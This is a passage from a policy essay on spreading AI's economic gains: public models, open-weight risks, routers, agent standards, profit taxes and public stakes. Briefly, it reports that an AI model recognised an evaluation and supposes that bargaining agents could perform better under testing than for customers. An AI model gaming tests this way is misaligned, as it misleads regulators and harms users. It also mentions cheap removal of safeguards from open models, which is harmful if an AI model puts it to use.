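The most direct way to widen access is to lend people a computer they couldn't afford. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, cost £225 million and has about 5,400 Nvidia chips for researchers. Each week it could run more than 20,000 research attempts as large as those in TasteVal, but it won't produce a rival to the leading models. Amazon plans to spend enough this year to buy a similar machine about every twelve hours.

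Public computers also do little about the most concentrated part of the supply chain, since a public computer full of Nvidia chips adds to Nvidia's sales. If chips are scarce, the government may outbid a start-up for them. Gahntz recommends attaching conditions to public money for AI and using government purchasing to support alternative suppliers. One condition could require anyone who trains a model on a public computer to publish the model's weights.

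A government could also pay for a model and give it away. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a price of zero gives customers the largest possible benefit, as Korinek and Vipra point out. A private developer that charges nothing can't recover its training costs, but a public budget can cover them. A $2 billion model would cost about $6 for each of 340 million Americans. The final training run needed to match that model a year later might cost about $1 per person, on Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

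American firms already get free models, many of them from China. A seven-month investigation by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that firms choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither company has paid the developers anything.

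The chairs fear that cheap models will become expensive to depend on. Some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. The report compares this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a firm that has downloaded a model can generally keep running it when the developer changes the terms for the next one. The firm would lose upgrades but not its service. Switching to another model would be disruptive but survivable. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months.

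Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists an American open-weight initiative among the House report's 12 recommendations, along with a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The announcement of the *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) says the committees examined whether American firms must choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If the ban came before the American alternative, it would settle that choice in favour of the expensive models. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who warn that such pressure raises costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the House report also acknowledges that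 America has no open-weight competitor at the price and performance customers want.

### Openness and security

Nobody can take back an open model once it has been released. People can copy it, modify it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. The House Homeland Security Committee report estimates that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove a model's safeguards.

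This matters more as the models improve. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the danger. The House report also describes attacks this autumn on several of South Korea's largest banks, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

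An American open-weight model would address the chairs' worries about Beijing's influence. But it could not be recalled either, and criminals could use it as readily as a Chinese one.

Restricted release can limit a model's full capabilities to a few organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, through a programme Anthropic runs with the US government. Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites any organisation doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the latest Mythos. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

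The restriction makes little difference to most businesses. A haulier that plans routes or bargains over fuel gets the same underlying model as a company on the approved list. The approved companies gain an advantage in the fields where Fable's safeguards restrict its use. In June, those safeguards passed requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions on average, but a firm that specialises in finding software flaws would presumably trigger them constantly. If its rival has Mythos, the firm is at a serious disadvantage and can't buy the same access.

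That disadvantage and the protection may both be short-lived. If Zhipu's model matches Mythos Preview, the restriction gave defenders about five months to fix their software and the chosen customers a similar head start. Five months is a short time in which to take over an industry, though it can be very valuable to a bank with thousands of flaws to repair.

Governments could reduce the favouritism without publishing the weights. They could require developers to state who qualifies for a restricted model, charge all qualifying users the same price and let an outside body hear appeals. They could also wait to support the release of open weights until an equally dangerous open model exists, when one more would add little risk. But that rule would always keep public models behind somebody else's, and a government can't easily judge when two models are equally dangerous.

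### Combining many smaller models

A business without the best model may manage with several ordinary ones. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which "judge" models rate thousands of existing models on qualities such as accuracy, bias or knowledge of the law. A "router" then uses the ratings and the customer's preferences to send each request, or each piece of it, to a suitable model.

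Suppose a frontier model costs 10 cents per task, a small one costs 1 cent, and the small one can handle 900 of a firm's 1,000 tasks. Sending every task to the frontier model costs $100. Using a router to send those 900 tasks to the small model and the rest to the frontier model costs $19. The router can also bring customers to a small developer whose model is excellent at Portuguese tax law, for example, and who struggles to reach them when people take every question to one general assistant.

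OpenRouter, the closest existing marketplace, handles only a small share of spending on language models. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, which builds routers, so they have a stake in the idea.

Some of Quirke and colleagues' theory doesn't carry over well to AI. They cite David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which two workers should specialise even if one is better at everything. That principle depends on the better worker having limited time. A surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist, because typing would take time away from surgery. But a developer can run another copy of its best model whenever it has the chips, so a specialist model has to be better or cheaper at its own job to survive. A lower price is probably enough for routine work, but customers may still prefer the strongest model throughout a long plan, in which one bad step can ruin the rest.

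If most firms relied on one router, it could also become a gatekeeper and charge developers for favourable treatment, much as a personal shopping agent could charge hotels. The scheme therefore needs judges that earn nothing from the models they rate.

### Minimum standards for consumers' agents

Independent judges would also help people who let AI bargain for them. Participants in Project Deal didn't notice when they had the weaker agent, so shopping around may not protect users. A regulator could require developers to put each bargaining agent through a standard set of negotiations and publish the result, like the energy label on a fridge. It could also make developers disclose any commission the agent earns from sellers, and ban agents that score below a minimum.

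Existing law does much less. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to deceive buyers into thinking they are dealing with a person. But a buyer who knows that the seller has an AI agent still doesn't know whose agent is better.

Publishing a score gives developers a reason to train for the test. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending-machine test and behaved oddly. A commercial agent that recognised a test could instead bargain much better during it than it does for customers. Regulators would need secret tests that change often, or records of real purchases.

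A minimum score may also remove the cheapest agents from the market, leaving some people with none, and it would raise new developers' costs. A rule about commissions looks more attractive because it costs little and addresses a conflict of interest that better bargaining skills cannot fix.

### Taxing excess profit

Better access to AI does little for someone who has nothing to sell and no business to run. Governments can tax the gains from AI to fund transfers to everyone.

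Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish the normal return on capital, which investors need to fund a project, from economic rent, which is anything above that. Suppose investors need a 10% return and expect an AI project to earn 12%. A 50% tax on the rent takes half of the extra two points and leaves 11%, so the project goes ahead. A 30% tax on the whole return leaves 8.4%, so they invest elsewhere.

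A government could therefore tax monopoly profits heavily without discouraging useful investment, if it can identify them. Identifying them is difficult in a winner-take-all market because the winner's profit has to make up for the losers' losses. In the example below, ten investors each put $10 billion into a different AI developer. One developer succeeds and returns $120 billion, and the other nine fail. The tax rate is 50%.

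| | Tax the winner only | Tax the winner and refund losers |
|---|---|---|
| Total invested | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Returned by the winner | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| Tax on the winner's $110 billion gain | $55 billion | $55 billion |
| Refund on the losers' $90 billion loss | None | $45 billion |
| Left for the ten investors | $65 billion | $110 billion |

The winner appears to have made a very large excess profit, but the group gained only $20 billion. If investors expect the first tax, none of them will invest. The second tax takes half of the group's gain, or $10 billion.

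Norway does something close to this with oil. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and refunds much of the tax value of their losses, and companies continue to drill there. It would be harder to persuade voters to accept such refunds for AI if the treasury had to send $45 billion to failed companies. Without the refunds, a windfall tax would have to apply only to returns well above the normal level, so that the winner was still compensated for the risk it took.

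Some proposals would tax AI itself. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing tokens only when final customers buy them, so that the tax works like a sales tax. If a haulier also had to pay it, the tax would discourage the haulier from using AI for planning that saves fuel. A tax on computing power has the same problem because it falls on equipment that firms use to produce other things.

That advice changes in the most extreme future they consider, in which AI systems own all the capital and reinvest most of their output. People would then consume too little for consumption taxes to capture much of the output, so the government would have to tax the AI capital directly. A higher tax now would leave less capital to grow and be taxed later. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. A different assumption about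 how willing people are to wait raises it to about 11%. These rates do little more than illustrate the logic, especially since the model has only one economy and the AI can't move its capital somewhere with lower taxes.

### Public stakes in AI companies

A government that owns shares doesn't have to separate rent from normal returns. The shares earn little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if it takes over much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as insurance, because the shares would pay most in a future where wages, and the taxes collected on them, fell.

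The best precedents again come from oil funds. According to Fortune (2026), Alaska's Permanent Fund holds $91 billion and has paid residents a dividend since 1982. The payment peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026. Norway's fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 per resident. It helps to pay for public services and sends no cheques to individuals.

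Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an even larger AI fund. His bill would give the public half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million (Fortune, 2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay every American about $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested a stake of only 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

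The table applies both stakes to the same companies and divides the income among 340 million people. Sanders's estimate implies that these companies are worth $14 trillion.

| | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $0.7 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Yearly payment if companies pay out 5% of their value | $103 | $1,029 |
| Yearly payment if companies pay out 1% of their value | $21 | $206 |

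The bottom row is closer to current practice, since the largest technology companies pay dividends of 1% or less, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay none. The fund could still pay everyone $1,000 by selling shares, but it would then own less of the companies each year. Alaska's fund is another reason for caution. It holds roughly $120,000 per resident, about six times as much as Sanders's would, but pays each resident only a little more than Sanders promises, partly because Alaska also uses the fund to support the state budget.

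Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that developers built their models from the work of millions of people without permission or payment. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) defends the plan on similar grounds. The idea also has some support on the right. In June, President Trump planned to discuss public stakes with AI companies, although Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed.

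The US government has already taken a stake of this kind in Intel, converting $8.9 billion of promised grants into 10% of the company at $20.47 a share in August 2025. At the current share price of around $120 reported in *Wind of change*, from the newsletter betterthanrandom, the stake would be worth about $52 billion, or roughly $150 per American. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, complains that such proposals leave the shares with the government and never explain how citizens would receive any money. This criticism is fair for the Intel stake but not for Sanders's plan, which includes a yearly payment.

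The government got its Intel shares in exchange for money. Sanders's bill would take half of each company for nothing, which is in effect a very large one-off tax on existing capital. In theory such a tax does no harm if nobody expects it, because the investment has already happened, but Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical because investors would fear a repeat. Under this bill they would know in advance, because it sets the size at which a growing company must hand over half its shares. An investor who puts $100 million into a start-up that should become worth $180 million would be left with $90 million, so fewer start-ups would challenge the leaders.

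Public ownership also gives the government a reason to protect high profits, so a government that depends on the dividend may be slower to bring an antitrust case. Suppose the public owned half of each haulier in the valley. If the hauliers moved from ordinary competition to a joint monopoly, the public would gain $200 a day in extra profit but lose $1,400 a day as customers. A fund that shares out monopoly profits is therefore a poor substitute for lower prices.

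### Company pledges

Companies could also volunteer to share their profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which an AI developer commits in advance to give away part of any profit above some extraordinary level, such as 1% of world output. That threshold would now be about $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned. The idea's main attraction is that a developer could sign today at almost no expected cost. The clause could also spread the money across the world, unlike a national fund.

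OpenAI's original structure was the closest thing to a real test. According to Korinek and Vipra, Microsoft's returns on its first $1 billion investment were reportedly capped at 100 times that amount, with anything above that going to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. In late 2024, when the company was valued at $157 billion, OpenAI committed to a restructuring that would leave the nonprofit with a minority stake. It completed the restructuring a year later and dropped the cap, long before the cap had produced any money for the public.

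A promise to share future profits is weakest once the profits are large, because people then have more reason to contest it. A gift of shares is harder to undo. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Elon Musk will give two SpaceX shares to every active Trump Account, a savings account for American children. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born between 2025 and 2028. The accounts have reached a total of more than $9 billion since July, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). Children without an account and people outside the United States get nothing from the SpaceX gift.

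### Bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues would rather have people earn their share by selling something developers need. A single novelist has no bargaining power, because a model trained without one novel is just as good. An organisation that represented most novelists could withhold their books until developers agreed to terms, such as payment, reports on how developers used the books and limits on what they built with them. Vincent and colleagues suggest similar organisations for journalists, researchers and ordinary users. They see these organisations as a check on AI's tendency to favour pooled capital.

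Competition law is an obstacle because it usually treats rivals who jointly set a price as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask competition authorities to create a "safe harbor" for groups that jointly negotiate a price for their data. These groups would also need better ways to estimate how much their data add to a model, because otherwise neither they nor the buyers would know what price was fair.

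News publishers have tried something similar in Canada, where a law led Google to agree to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta removed news from its platforms there rather than pay. Authors who jointly sued Anthropic over pirated books won a $1.5 billion settlement in 2025, or about $3,000 per book. That is a useful sum for a writer, but the whole settlement divided among all Americans would be $4.40 each. Payments for data are therefore a way to support people who produce information, not a general dividend.

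Developers may also be able to get the information without paying. The House report describes Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. A developer that trains on another model's outputs gets much of the writers' work indirectly, and a writers' organisation would find that very hard to prove.

The form of payment affects competition too. If writers charge each developer a flat $100 million, a developer that sells a billion units pays 10 cents per unit, while one that sells 100 million pays $1. A royalty of 10 cents per unit would raise the same amount from the large developer without giving it an advantage.

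### When one country acts alone

Norway's oil can't leave the country, but an AI developer can transfer ownership of its models to a foreign subsidiary and build its next data centre abroad. Suppose a country raises its tax on AI profits from 20% to 40%, and developers there make $10 billion in profit. If all the profit stays, the country collects an extra $2 billion. If more than half leaves, it collects less than before, and it may also lose jobs and computing capacity. Large public stakes in developers create the same incentive to leave. The United States can risk higher taxes and larger stakes than most countries can because so many leading developers, investors and customers are there.

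In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. But in January 2026 the participants exempted groups with American parent companies from the main enforcement rules, on the grounds that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. The exempted groups include most of the leading AI developers.

A second part of the 2021 agreement came closer to a shared tax on rents, but it never took effect. It treated the largest companies' profit above 10% of revenue as excess. Countries where the customers lived could have taxed a quarter of this excess, even if the company had no office there. For a country such as Kenya, which uses AI but has no leading developer, this might have been worth more than any American fund.

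Taxes on sales are harder to escape, because a developer can move its head office more easily than it can move its customers. Korinek and Lockwood note that governments could tax consumers' use of AI through existing value-added and sales taxes. Customers would bear some of the cost, and a tax aimed at foreign technology companies can provoke retaliation. Canada dropped its 3% tax on digital services in June 2025, a day before the first payments fell due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.
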